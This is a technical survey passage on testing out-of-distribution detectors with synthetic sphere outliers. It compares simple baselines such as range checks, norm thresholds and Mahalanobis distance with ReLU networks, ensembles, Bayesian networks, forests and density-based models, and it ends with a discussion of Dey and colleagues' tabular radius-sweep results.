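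A norm threshold flags inputs whose norm is at least R. This rule succeeds by construction, because every outlier has norm R and no sample used to set R has a larger norm.

These rules respond to different properties of the outliers, as some variations on the test show.

| Test points | Coordinates outside [0,1] | Mean pixel value | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 0% | 0.43 | 27.7 |
| Sphere around the origin, radius 49.9 | 63% | 0 ± 0.016 | 49.9 |
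| Sphere around the origin, radius 27.7 | 52% | 0 ± 0.009 | 27.7 |
| Sphere around a grey mean image (0.43), radius 27.7 | 32% | 0.43 ± 0.009 | about 36.6 |
| Box noise | 0% | 0.50 ± 0.005 | 32.0 |

Shrinking the sphere defeats the norm threshold, but the mean pixel value is still far too low. Moving the centre to the mean image corrects the mean pixel value and brings the norm below that of the brightest photographs. However, about a third of the coordinates are still impossible, so the range check works on all three spheres. (A threshold on the distance from the mean image would also work on the recentred sphere, again by construction, if its radius is the largest such distance in the training data.)

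None of the three rules catches box noise, so by this standard sphere outliers are an easier test for an image detector than the noise images researchers already use. A rule that compares neighbouring pixels would catch both, since neighbours in a photograph usually have similar values. Neighbouring pixels differ by 0.33 on average in box noise and by about 1.0 in a sphere outlier.

The norm can be surprisingly hard for a neural network to learn. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. After 50 million training points, it made no errors on 20 million random test points. But when they searched along the inner sphere from random starting points, they found misclassified points at an average distance of only 0.18. Random sampling had missed these errors because they occupy a tiny part of the sphere.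 A detector with a perfect score on 1,000 sphere outliers may likewise fail elsewhere on the same sphere.

### Reporting the simple rules

If a range check has an AUROC of 1, the same AUROC from a learned detector is not evidence that the detector can do anything more. Anyone who publishes a result on sphere outliers should therefore report at least the range check and the norm threshold as baselines.

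For tables, the range has to come from the training data, and the check becomes less reliable as columns are added. In any given column, a new ID row has a probability of 1/(n + 1) of setting a new maximum, and the same probability of setting a new minimum. With d columns, the chance of a false alarm can therefore be as high as 2d/(n + 1). For 1,000 training rows, that is 4% with 20 columns and 20% with 100. Counting the columns that are out of range, or measuring how far out they are, gives a score that can be thresholded as usual.

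Dey and colleagues compared their methods on tabular data with the original models and with two standard ways of recalibrating confidence, isotonic and sigmoid regression, but not with a norm rule. Their methods improve greatly on the original models. A program that returned the class frequencies from the training data whenever an input's norm reached R, and otherwise left the model alone, would also improve greatly on them, with an OOD calibration error of about zero at every radius in their sweep and almost no effect on ID inputs.

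The comparison also matters outside artificial tests. Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested simple rules against six deep-learning detectors on sensor data, and they describe the range check as the minimum that any advanced method should beat. The table gives the F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies found. SWaT and WADI contain readings from water systems, and SMD from computer servers.

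| Method | SWaT | WADI (112 sensors) | SMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.218 | 0.101 | 0.080 |
| Range check | 0.231 | 0.465 | 0.132 |
| Norm | 0.782 | 0.513 | 0.404 |
| Distance to nearest training point | 0.782 | 0.568 | 0.463 |
| PCA error | 0.833 | 0.655 | 0.572 |
| Six deep detectors | 0.765–0.810 | 0.441–0.571 | 0.415–0.526 |

PCA error is the part of an input left over after principal component analysis reconstructs it from the main directions of variation in the training data. It beat all six deep detectors on all three datasets. The norm alone, which is the length of the input vector, beat four of them on SWaT but none on SMD. Sarfraz and colleagues chose every method's threshold using the test data, which inflates all the scores, and they consider SWaT too flawed for further use as a benchmark. Even so, readers could not tell from the deep detectors' scores alone that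 the norm could do about as well on SWaT.

*Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) had already reported finding no paper with strong, reproducible evidence that deep learning outperformed much simpler methods at detecting anomalies in time series.

### Gaussian data: only the norm differs

Sphere outliers are easy to separate from images because the images all point in roughly the same direction. Data without a preferred direction make a much harder test. Suppose the ID data are 10,000 standard normal vectors in 784 dimensions. Their squared norms average 784, so a typical norm is 28. The largest norm among the 10,000 is about 30.7, which becomes R.

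The sampler described earlier also starts from a standard normal vector and changes its length, so in this case a sphere outlier is a new ID input stretched by about 10%. Any score that ignores length therefore has an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

Most of the clues that worked for images are now weak or absent.

- **Coordinates:** their standard deviation is 1.10 for the outliers and 1 for the data. A range check based on the training data would flag roughly 40% of the outliers, but also about 15% of new ID inputs.
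- **Mean coordinate:** it is close to 0 for both groups.
- **Angles:** the outliers are nearly at right angles to the ID inputs, but so are the ID inputs to each other.
- **Distances:** an outlier is typically 41.6 from an ID input, and two ID inputs are typically 39.6 apart.

The norm still separates the groups well because it varies so little. In *VAE with Hyperspherical Coordinates*, Ascarate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) note that the norms of standard normal vectors follow a chi distribution and that the vectors lie in a shell of radius about √d. The standard deviation of the norm is about 0.71 however large d is, so the shell gets thinner only relative to its radius. Harikumar and Rana overstate this when they write that a shell of any fixed width contains nearly all the points once d is large enough. With d = 784, the outliers are almost four standard deviations beyond the typical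 norm.

This example has parallels in practice. Training a variational autoencoder pushes its compressed vectors towards a standard normal distribution. Ascarate and colleagues argue that this makes anomalies harder to find, because in high dimensions a score computed from such vectors varies little, so normal and anomalous inputs get similar scores. They instead train the network to move the vectors for normal data towards one direction, where they form a compact cluster. The anomaly score is then the average distance to the three nearest training vectors. Ordinary images share a direction without such training, because their pixel values are all positive.

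### Correlated data: Mahalanobis distance explodes

Real measurements are rarely independent. Suppose the 784 columns come in 392 pairs, like pairs of thermometers in the same room. Each column has mean 0 and variance 1, and the two columns in a pair have a correlation of 0.99. If we divide their sum and difference by √2, the scaled sum has variance 1.99 and the scaled difference has variance 0.01. Replacing each pair with these two values rotates the data, which leaves all norms and distances unchanged.

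The variances still add up to 784, so a typical norm is still 28. The norms vary a little more than before, and the largest of 10,000 is about 31.9. A sphere outlier has the same variance in every direction, 31.9²/784, or about 1.3. That is less than the data's variance in the sums, but 130 times its variance in the differences. In the thermometer example, each of the outlier's readings looks normal by itself, but some pairs disagree by amounts that never occur in the data.

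Mahalanobis distance measures this disagreement. *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance* (Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc, 2022) gives the formula as √((u − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(u − μ)), where u is the input, μ is the mean of the data and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records the variances and correlations. Once the data are written as sums and differences, the formula divides each coordinate's squared deviation from the mean by that coordinate's variance, adds the results and takes the square root.

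| Input | Total from the 392 sums | Total from the 392 differences | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical ID input | 392 | 392 | 28 |
| Sphere outlier | about 256 | about 50,900 | about 226 |

The outlier's norm is only 14% above the typical ID norm, but its Mahalanobis distance is eight times the typical ID distance. Nearly all of the increase comes from dividing by 0.01. In general, the average squared Mahalanobis distance of outliers on a sphere around the mean is R² times the average of 1/λ, where the λs are the variances along the rotated axes. A few directions in which the data barely vary can therefore account for most of this average.

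Maciejewski and colleagues also describe a version that needs less computation because it uses the variance of each original column and ignores the correlations. In this example every column has variance 1, so this version is just the norm, 31.9 against 28. The gap between the two versions helps check whether a detector's success comes from correlations or from length. PCA error can also detect the disagreement if its main directions are the sums.

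Maciejewski and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation where the outliers came from clusters shifted away from the ID mean instead of from a sphere. They used 2,000 dimensions, 20,000 samples and OOD data with uncorrelated features. To measure separation, they divided the difference between the average ID and OOD distances by its standard error. This ratio was 95 when the ID features were also uncorrelated, and 1,278 when 1,000 of the ID features had a correlation of 0.5.

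The accuracy of the distance depends on how well Σ is estimated. In the uncorrelated simulation with 5,000 samples, new ID data had much larger distances than the training data, with a separation of 708 between the two groups, compared with just 39 between the OOD data and the new ID data. Sphere outliers in strongly correlated data are usually so distant that estimation errors matter less.

In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. For points on the sphere with R = 49.9, about 43% of neighbouring pairs in the same colour channel differ by more than 1, which is impossible in a valid image.

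### In low dimensions, some outliers look normal

Almost everything above depends on d being large. The table shows how the geometry changes with dimension. Its last two columns assume 10,000 standard normal ID vectors.

| Dimensions | Standard deviation of the angle around 90° | Chance that no coordinate is negative | Average ID norm | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52° | 25% | 1.25 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 19° | 0.1% | 3.1 | 6.0 |
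| 100 | 5.8° | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 10.0 | 12.8 |
| 784 | 2.0° | 10⁻²³⁶ | 28.0 | 30.7 |
| 3,072 | 1.0° | 10⁻⁹²⁵ | 55.4 | 58.1 |

For Gaussian data, R is three and a half times the average norm in two dimensions but only 5% above it in 3,072 dimensions. Cai and colleagues find that all angles between 0 and 180 degrees are equally likely in two dimensions, but that their distribution is already close to a bell curve by five dimensions.

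R is the norm of a training input, so the sphere passes through at least one training point. With thousands of dimensions this is harmless, because random outliers practically never land near that point. In two dimensions the sphere is a circle, and one outlier in 18 falls within 10 degrees of the training point.

Other training points can also be close to the circle. In their two-dimensional simulations, Dey and colleagues drew training data from a square with corners at (±1, ±1). If the data fill the square, the circle of radius R passes through or very near all four corners, and about 13% of the circle lies within 0.1 of the square. High confidence is reasonable that close to the training data, so a high MMC on this circle is weak evidence of a fault.

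Increasing the radius prevents outliers from landing close to training inputs. On a sphere of radius 1.5R, every outlier is at least 0.5R from every training input, in any number of dimensions. For data with only a few columns, the results at 1.5R or 2R are therefore easier to interpret than those at R.

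## How different detectors behave on the sphere and beyond it

A norm threshold passes the sphere test because its score rises with distance. Outside the data, a trained model's score depends on how its formula behaves where no training example constrained it. For several common kinds of model, a tester can work out that behavior before drawing any outliers.

### ReLU networks

Each unit in a layer of a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called a bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In any region of the input space where no unit switches on or off, the network is therefore an affine function, f(x) = Vx + a. The matrix V has one row of slopes per class, and the constant vector a comes from the biases. The entries of f(x) are the logits, one per class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of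 each logit and dividing it by the sum of these exponentials.

A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N patterns of units switched on and off, so it divides the input space into a finite number of regions. Each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Hein and colleagues use these two facts to show that a ray from the origin eventually stays in one region, because it cannot return to a convex region after leaving it and has only finitely many regions to enter.

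From then on, the logit of class k at the point mx is m(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k is the k-th row of V. As m grows, the gap between the logit with the largest slope and each of the others increases without limit. This proves the theorem that if no region's V has two identical rows, then for almost every x there is a class whose probability at mx tends to 1 as m grows. The exceptions are directions in which two classes tie for the largest slope, and a random direction has probability zero of being one of them.

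Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a trained network where V has identical rows, unless the network's output is constant anyway. That seems right for wide networks, but in a narrow one, all the units in the last hidden layer could be inactive beyond some point on a ray, which would make V zero and the confidence constant from that point on.

A radius sweep that reuses the same directions moves each point along one of the rays in the theorem. Confidence tends to 1 along almost all of these rays as the radius grows, and it never exceeds 1, so the MMC on the sphere also tends to 1.

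### How soon confidence rises

The theorem is about the limit and doesn't specify a radius by which the confidence must be high. In a two-class network with no biases, multiplying the input by m multiplies the logits by m, so if the gap between the logits is 1 at radius R, it is m at radius mR. The confidence is then 1/(1 + e^(−m)), which is 0.73 at R, 0.95 at 3R and 0.993 at 5R.

Suppose the network's confidence on ID inputs lies between 0.90 and 0.98. If all the outliers behave like this one, a detector based on confidence has an AUROC of 1 at R and 0 at 5R. If the gap at R were 0.1 instead, the confidence would be only 0.62 at 5R and would not reach 0.993 until 50R.

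Biases can make confidence fall before it rises. If the gap is 2m − 4, confidence is 0.88 at R, 0.50 at 2R and 0.998 at 5R. A tester who stopped at 2R would report that the network becomes less confident with distance.

A test at R alone therefore cannot confirm or refute the theorem, because confidence that is low at R can still approach 1 further out, and confidence that is high at R can still fall. For the network trained with ACET on handwritten digits, the median factor was three thousand trillion, so confidence may approach its limit only very far beyond R.

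Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all the logits by a constant T. With T = 10, confidence reaches 0.993 at a radius of 50R instead of 5R, but it still approaches 1 as the radius grows. With two classes, the AUROC stays the same at every radius, because dividing every gap between the logits by 10 doesn't change the order of the scores.

Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function (RBF) networks, whose logits are weighted sums of bumps exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²) centred on the training points x_l. Far from the data, every bump is close to 0, so all the logits are too. With K classes, each probability is within ε of 1/K once the squared distance to the nearest training point is at least

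(1/γ) · log(α / log(1 + Kε)),

where α is the largest total difference between two classes' weights.

This guarantee applies once an outlier is far enough from the training images. For the colour images in the previous section, γ = 1/17.5² makes the bumps about as wide as the distance between two ordinary photographs. With this γ, α = 1,000, ten classes and ε = 0.01, the required distance is 53. Outliers at R = 49.9 are only about 50 from the darkest training images, so the guarantee doesn't quite cover them, but it does cover outliers on a sphere of radius 1.1R.

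The ReLU theorem dates from 2018, and many networks now use smoother activation functions. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) warn in *Exactness at Inference* that the theorem does not automatically extend to these networks. They measured a GELU network whose errors diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit, a common smooth alternative to ReLU, grows linearly on one side and flattens to zero on the other. This is probably because a network has units with weights of both signs, so some of them keep growing whichever way the input moves.

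Transformers depart further from the theorem. Most apply layer normalisation just before the final layer, rescaling that layer's inputs to a fixed spread. Their logits therefore cannot grow without limit, but they can still settle at values that give high confidence.

### Ensembles and Bayesian networks

Combining several networks might seem to solve the problem. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, analysed four common measures of uncertainty:

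- the highest class probability;
- the variance of the class probabilities across networks;
- the entropy of the averaged probabilities;
- the mutual information, which is the entropy of the average minus the average entropy of the individual networks.

The networks can be trained separately as an ensemble or made from one network by switching off random units. Ulmer and Cinà multiply one coordinate of the input by a growing factor and prove that all four measures converge to fixed values, provided that V has no zero entries in the region where the input ends up. Each network's logits go to plus or minus infinity, so its probabilities and anything computed from them stop changing.

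A fixed value need not be a confident one. Suppose that five networks have each become certain of one of two classes.

| Networks choosing each class | Averaged confidence | Class variance | Entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 and 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 and 2 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

If all five networks agree, the outlier looks like the most clear-cut ID input. If they split three to two, all four measures show high uncertainty, and a detector would probably catch the outlier. The theorem doesn't determine which happens.

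Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these methods cannot reliably identify OOD inputs, but the theorem alone does not establish this. A detector whose score converges can still identify OOD inputs if the limit lies outside the usual range of ID scores, and some detectors described below converge to a fixed score by design. Further support for the conclusion comes from experiments on two interlocking crescents of points, where most of the models had open-ended regions of constant certainty. This pattern was weaker in an ensemble whose training encouraged its members to differ.

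The proof also scales only one coordinate at a time, while a radius sweep scales all of them. Applying Hein and colleagues' theorem to each network is enough for the sweep. On almost every ray, the confidence of each network in a finite ensemble approaches 1 for one class as the radius grows, so the averaged confidence approaches the share of networks that make the most common prediction.

The condition on V fails where a decision boundary runs parallel to an axis, but only 6.3% of the points in one of Ulmer and Cinà's plots had a V with a zero entry. Ulmer and Cinà left GELU networks and discrete features to future work.

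A Bayesian neural network averages its predictions over a distribution of weights. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proved that, with a Gaussian distribution over the weights and two classes, confidence far from the data stays below 1. Their later paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), explained why these networks can still be overconfident far from the data.

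With two classes, the averaged confidence is approximately σ(g/√(1 + πv/8)), where g is the mean gap between the logits, v is its variance, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). At large distances, g grows in proportion to the distance and v in proportion to its square. The square root therefore grows as fast as g, and the confidence levels off at a constant, which can be high. One remedy is to add a random function, built from infinitely many ReLU features, whose variance grows with the cube of the distance.

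The table continues the example with g = m. The Bayesian network has variance m², and the extended one has m² + m³.

| Radius | Single network | Bayesian network | With added variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 3R | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 5R | 0.993 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 20R | 1.000 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| 100R | 1.000 | 0.83 | 0.54 |

The extended network's confidence tends to 0.5, but so slowly that a sweep out to 5R would barely show the decline. The constants here are arbitrary, so a real network's confidence could decline at a much smaller or larger radius.

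### Decision forests

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the temperature is above 24 °C, to sort each input into a leaf. The leaf holds the class frequencies of the training examples that reached it. The thresholds lie between training values, so the outermost leaves extend indefinitely beyond the training data. If 19 of the 20 training readings above 24 °C came from a faulty machine, the tree gives a fault probability of 0.95 at both 25 °C and 25,000 °C.

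Dey and colleagues describe trees and ReLU networks with the same formula, an affine function on each cell of a partition. A tree's function has zero slope on every cell, so its confidence stays constant where a network's would keep rising.

Dey and colleagues used forests of 500 trees, with no limit on depth and as little as one training example per leaf. Trees grown this deep usually give one class a probability of 1, so the forest's confidence is roughly the share of trees that predict the most common class. Nearly all the trees agree far out in a direction where the outermost training data belong to one class. Where the outermost data are mixed, the trees disagree, and confidence can stay low however far out the point is. The MMC therefore levels off at a value that depends on the dataset.

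The forest's curve may level off later than expected. In the earlier example with 10,000 standard normal vectors in 784 dimensions, the coordinates of an outlier at R have a standard deviation of 1.10, so most of them are ordinary values and the forest is hardly extrapolating. Even at 5R, about half of the coordinates are within the range of the training data. A flat curve between R and 2R would not show that the forest has reached its limit.

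### Gaussian mixtures

Hein and colleagues called it a very important open problem to find neural networks that provably lose confidence far from the data. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, solved it by leaving the network alone and adding two density models, one for ID data and one for outliers. With M classes, the combined probability of class y is

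p(y|x) = [p_in(x)·q(y|x) + λ·p_out(x)/M] / [p_in(x) + λ·p_out(x)],

where q is the network's own probability and λ, which they set to 1, is the assumed ratio of outliers to ID inputs. If p_in is much larger than p_out, the result is close to the network's answer. If it is much smaller, every class gets about 1/M.

Both densities are mixtures of Gaussians. Meinke and Hein used 100 Gaussians for each and fitted p_out to a large collection of miscellaneous small images. The guarantee requires every Gaussian in p_out to be wider than every Gaussian in p_in. Wider Gaussians decay more slowly, so p_in/p_out tends to 0 as distance from the training data grows. By the theorem, for any ε > 0 there is a distance from the training data beyond which no class has a probability above (1 + ε)/M. The theorem holds for any q, including one computed by a ReLU network.

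Whether this helps at R depends on the widths. Suppose that each mixture has a single bell, both are centred on the origin, and their widths are 1 and θ. At distance r in d dimensions,

p_in/p_out = θ^d · exp(−(r²/2)(1 − 1/θ²)).

The factor θ^d arises because a wide bell spreads the same total probability over a larger volume. In this example, the ID data is again standard normal, with 10,000 samples.

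| Dimensions | R | θ | Radius where the densities are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.0 | 2 | 4.3 (0.72R) |
| 784 | 30.7 | 2 | 38.1 (1.24R) |
| 784 | 30.7 | 1.1 | 29.3 (0.96R) |

In 10 dimensions with θ = 2, p_in and p_out are almost equal at R. With the same widths in 784 dimensions, p_in at R is still about e^190 times p_out, so the model's confidence matches the network's. By 1.3R, it has fallen to 1/M. A tester who tried only R would conclude that this detector fails, even though its guarantee holds a little further out. With θ = 1.1, the detector passes at R, but about 3% of new ID inputs also lie beyond the point where p_out overtakes p_in and lose much of their confidence.

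The guarantee should take effect by R on photographs, because sphere outliers are extremely far from photographs by Meinke and Hein's distance measure. Like Mahalanobis distance, this measure gives extra weight to directions in which the data barely vary.

Comparing the largest value of the in-distribution density p_in in a ball with the smallest value of the out-distribution density p_out there gives a bound on the confidence over the whole ball. If the distances are Euclidean, the same reasoning works for an entire sphere around the origin, because every point on a sphere of radius ρ is at least ρ − ‖μ‖ and at most ρ + ‖μ‖ from the centre μ of a bell-shaped component. This bound covers every point on the sphere, including small regions of error that 1,000 random outliers would probably miss.

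The method is weak close to the data, where Gaussian mixtures are too crude to describe complicated images. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) replaces the mixtures with a second network, which estimates the probability that an input is ID as 1/(1 + e^(−g(x))). All the weights in the second network's last layer are forced to be negative. The features entering that layer are never negative, so g falls as they grow.

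With K classes, the combined confidence is at most 1/K plus (1 − 1/K) times the estimated probability of being ID. With ten classes and an estimate of 0.01, this bound is 0.109. The argument holds only if at least one feature keeps growing along the ray. If all the features are zero, g is at its maximum and, by the second network's estimate, the outlier is as typical as any input can be.

### Densities of compressed features

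Posterior Network replaces the usual class probabilities with counts of imaginary observations. Charpentier and colleagues first use an encoder, a neural network that compresses the input x to a short vector z. They then fit a density P(z|c) to the compressed vectors of each class c, using a normalising flow, a flexible model whose density always integrates to 1. With N_c training examples in class c, the pseudo-count is

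β_c = N_c · P(z|c),

and the predicted probability of class c is (1 + β_c) divided by the sum of 1 + β over all the classes.

With two classes and pseudo-counts of 98 and 0, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. If the density falls until the counts are 0.5 and 0, the probabilities become 0.6 and 0.4, and when both counts are 0, they are equal. Each density integrates to 1, so raising it near the training data must lower it elsewhere, and the model therefore needs no outliers for training.

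The encoder is the weak point because the densities depend only on the information it keeps. An encoder that adds two columns together maps (500, −500) and (0, 0) to the same value. Vectors in random high-dimensional directions lose most of their length in the same way. Suppose the encoder keeps 10 perpendicular directions out of 784 and the ID data are standard normal. The compressed coordinates then have a standard deviation of 1.10 for an outlier at R, compared with 1 for ID data. A detector that used the density of z would have an AUROC of only about 0.61, although the norm of the original input separates the two groups almost perfectly. At 2R, its AUROC would be about 0.99.

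*Natural Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues, 2021) introduces the successor model, which needs only one density for all classes. The paper proves that, with a ReLU encoder, the density of the compressed vector tends to 0 along almost every ray if two conditions hold. The rows of V must be linearly independent in each region, so that almost every ray leads to infinity in the compressed space too. The density must also have bounded derivatives, which rules out ever thinner spikes far from the data.

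Independence is a stronger requirement than the one in the theorem on overconfidence, which is only that no two rows are identical. If too few units are on in an outer region, V cannot have independent rows there, and the compressed vector may stop moving in some or all directions. The paper describes the condition as realistic for trained networks without constant outputs. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), which predicts how single cells respond to interventions, relies on the result for its own behaviour far from the training data. The result is again a limit, and the example with 10 directions nearly fails at R even though it satisfies both conditions.

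### Kernel density forests and networks

Dey and colleagues keep a trained forest or ReLU network's partition of the input space but discard the functions that extend indefinitely. They drop every cell without training data and fit a Gaussian in each remaining cell, using the mean and variance of the training points in each coordinate.

For a new input, their method uses only the Gaussian of the nearest cell, measured by what they call geodesic distance. In a forest, this distance is one minus the share of trees in which two inputs reach the same leaf. In a network, it is one minus the share of paths through the layers along which the same units are on for both inputs. Within the cell, the Gaussian uses ordinary Euclidean distance, and the share of each class's training data in the cell determines how much density that class receives.

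Far from the training data, the Gaussian is nearly 0 for every class, and dividing one class's density by the total would give 0/0. Dey and colleagues avoid this by adding b/log(n) to each class's density, where n is the number of training examples. Where the Gaussians are negligible, every class has the same density, b/log(n), and Bayes' rule returns the class frequencies in the training data. Their Proposition 2 states this limit as an input's distance from the nearest training point tends to infinity, assuming that the Gaussians' widths are bounded and not zero.

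An example with two equally common classes in two dimensions shows how quickly the constant outweighs the data as distance grows. The nearest cell has a Gaussian of width 0.1 and contains 2% of the first class and none of the second. With n = 10,000 and b = 1, the added constant is about 0.109. The probability of the first class is 0.80 at the cell's centre, 0.58 at a distance of 0.2 and 0.51 at 0.3. If the largest training norm is 1 and all the cells are about this narrow, an outlier at radius R may still be close enough to training data at the edge to get a confident prediction. At 1.5R, every outlier is at least 0.5 from every cell's centre, and the predicted probabilities are essentially the class frequencies.

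The choice of b matters more in high dimensions. In 100 dimensions, a Gaussian of width 1 has a peak density of about 10⁻⁴⁰, so a constant of 0.1 would far exceed it and the model would return the class frequencies even for ID inputs. The paper's hyperparameter tables give b as exp(−10⁻⁷), which is almost exactly 1. This may be a misprint for a much smaller number, and anyone reproducing the method should check the code.

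The assumption about widths matters because a corrupt record can make a width enormous, even though any finite dataset has finite variance. If an outer cell contains one record at 12 and another at 3,000 in some column, its Gaussian has a width of about 1,500 in that column. The confidence could then stay high far beyond the genuine data.

Meinke and Hein's theorem gives a guarantee at finite distances for one fitted model. This is consistent with the "no free lunch" theorem, which Dey and colleagues use to explain the lack of such a guarantee, saying that none could work for all training distributions. For a kernel density forest, let s be the largest width, A the highest density any class reaches under a Gaussian, and c the added constant. No class's probability exceeds its training frequency by more than a factor of 1 + ε if the input is at least s·√(2 ln(A/(cε))) from every centre. In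 the two-dimensional example with ε = 0.01, this distance is 0.34. A tester could compute it before the sweep to check whether R is large enough.

For images, Dey and colleagues apply the method to the features of a vision transformer, so the distance in Proposition 2 is between features rather than pixels. Vision transformers normally end in layer normalisation, which keeps their features within a bounded region. An image's features therefore cannot move arbitrarily far from the training features, however bright the image is, so the proposition gives no guarantee for spheres in pixel space.

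### Networks trained on box noise

Box noise is a convenient source of training outliers because it needs no extra data. Hein and colleagues' simpler method, CEDA, fills half of each training batch with noise images and penalises confident predictions on them. ACET adds the search described earlier. In both methods, half of the noise consists of real images with shuffled pixels, and all of it is blurred. It is therefore not quite box noise, but its values stay between 0 and 1.

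This training does not directly constrain the network outside the hypercube. For example, a hidden unit that computes ReLU(−x₁), where x₁ is the first pixel value, outputs 0 for every valid image and every noise image. Adding it would not change the training loss, whatever weight connects it to the logits. On sphere outliers, x₁ is negative half of the time. When it is, with R = 49.9 and a weight of 100, the unit would typically raise a logit by about 60, enough for the network to assign that class a probability of nearly 1.

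Training is unlikely to produce such an extreme unit. A unit that never switches on gets no gradient from the data, and weight decay, which Hein and colleagues used in all their networks, gradually shrinks its weights. In practice, low confidence inside the hypercube may well persist for some distance outside it. But these are still ReLU networks, so the theorem applies and confidence must eventually rise.

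Adding sphere outliers to the training data would move the same problem to larger radii. A network trained to be unsure at radius R would probably pass the test there, and the tester would learn little from that result. The sweep would become informative only at radii left out of training.

### Scores that use only direction

Some detectors compare only the direction of a network's features with typical directions for each class, often by computing a cosine. If the network has ReLU units and no biases, multiplying the input by a positive m multiplies its features by m and leaves their direction unchanged. The score is then the same at R, 5R and R/100. A sweep over radii that reuses the same input directions therefore gives a flat curve, and the larger radii add no information.

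A detector that ignores the norm can still pass the sphere test when the inliers are photographs, because sphere outliers point in very different directions from photographs and the network's features may preserve some of that difference. It cannot pass when the inliers are standard normal data, because the outliers then differ from them only in norm.

With biases, the radius matters at first but eventually stops mattering. Suppose the features of an outlier at radius mR are (3m + 4, 4m − 3) and the typical direction for a class is (1, 0). The cosine between them is 0.99 at m = 1, 0.75 at m = 5 and 0.6 in the limit. A detector that rejects cosines below 0.8 would accept this outlier at R and reject it at 5R. With other biases, it could reject an outlier at R and accept it at 5R.

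Subtracting the mean from the input has the same effect as a bias, so a network without explicit biases may still give a curve that isn't flat. A tester who expects a flat curve should therefore centre the sphere on the point that preprocessing maps to zero, which is the training mean for standardised data.

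## What published experiments outside the normal range found

*Deep Discriminative to Kernel Generative Networks for Calibrated Inference* (Dey, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports a radius sweep on 46 tabular datasets from OpenML-CC18, a public collection of classification problems. The final version of the paper, *Simple Calibration via Geodesic Kernels* (Transactions on Machine Learning Research, June 2025), repeats the sweep on 45 datasets, leaving out one on which neither a random forest nor a neural network could beat guessing.

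### The sweep on 45 tables

Dey and colleagues drew 1,000 points from each sphere, at radii from 1 to 5 (R is 1 after the rescaling described earlier), and repeated the experiment ten times per dataset. The parent models were random forests and ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 1,000 units. They compared each parent with the kernel density model built from it and with two recalibrated versions of the parent, one using isotonic regression and the other sigmoid regression. In every case, they used 70% of the training data to fit the model and the rest to calibrate it.

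They divide by the largest norm to confine the training data to the unit circle, and give no other reason for doing so. They cite no earlier source for the procedure and do not claim to have invented it. Their choice of radius seems to be uncommon. Möller and colleagues, for example, let the user pick the radius to control how far out the points lie.

Dey and colleagues also treat all points up to distance 1 as in-distribution and only those beyond it as OOD. This is reasonable in two dimensions but not in a hundred. With 10,000 standard normal training inputs in 100 dimensions, a point at half of R has a norm of 6.4. That is about five standard deviations below the typical norm of 10, which makes the point as unlike the training data as many points outside the sphere.

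### What the OOD calibration error measures

Dey and colleagues introduced the OOD calibration error, described earlier in words. For n outliers x₁ to xₙ, it is

(1/n) · Σᵢ | max_y p(y|xᵢ) − max_y P(y) |,

where p(y|xᵢ) is the model's probability for class y and P(y) is the frequency of that class in the training data. The formula follows from their definition of an ideal model, which gives the true class probabilities wherever the data are dense and the class frequencies everywhere else.

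The 2022 version averages the confidences before taking the absolute difference, so overconfidence on some outliers can cancel underconfidence on others. In the earlier example with a 70% class, the 2022 formula gives 0 and the final one gives 0.2. The two formulas agree when all classes are equally common, because then confidence cannot fall below the class frequency.

Raw errors are hard to compare across datasets because they depend on how many classes there are and how common each one is. A model that is certain of its prediction for every outlier has an error of 0.5 with two equally common classes and 0.9 with ten, but only 0.1 if one class makes up 90% of the data. Dey and colleagues report each method's improvement over its parent, which makes comparison somewhat easier.

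They also argue that calibration is harder than detection, because a well-calibrated model can detect outliers while a good detector may be badly calibrated. But a well-calibrated model can't always detect outliers. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and half of the ID inputs are equally likely to belong to either one. A perfectly calibrated model gives those inputs a confidence of 0.5 and the other ID inputs a confidence near 1. If it also gives every outlier 0.5, its OOD calibration error is zero. With confidence as the score, however, its AUROC is only 0.75. Its FPR95 is 100%, because any threshold that accepts 95% of the ID inputs must accept a confidence of 0.5. The tabular study reports calibration but not AUROC, so a low calibration error there does not show that the model could have detected the sphere outliers.

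### Results on the tables

Dey and colleagues plot the tabular results as curves and describe them in words, without a table of values.

| Method | Classification accuracy | ID calibration | OOD calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density forest and network | Similar to the parent's or better | Better than the parent's | Better than the parent's "by a huge margin" |
| Isotonic and sigmoid regression | Usually lower than the parent's | Better than the parent's | Fails completely |

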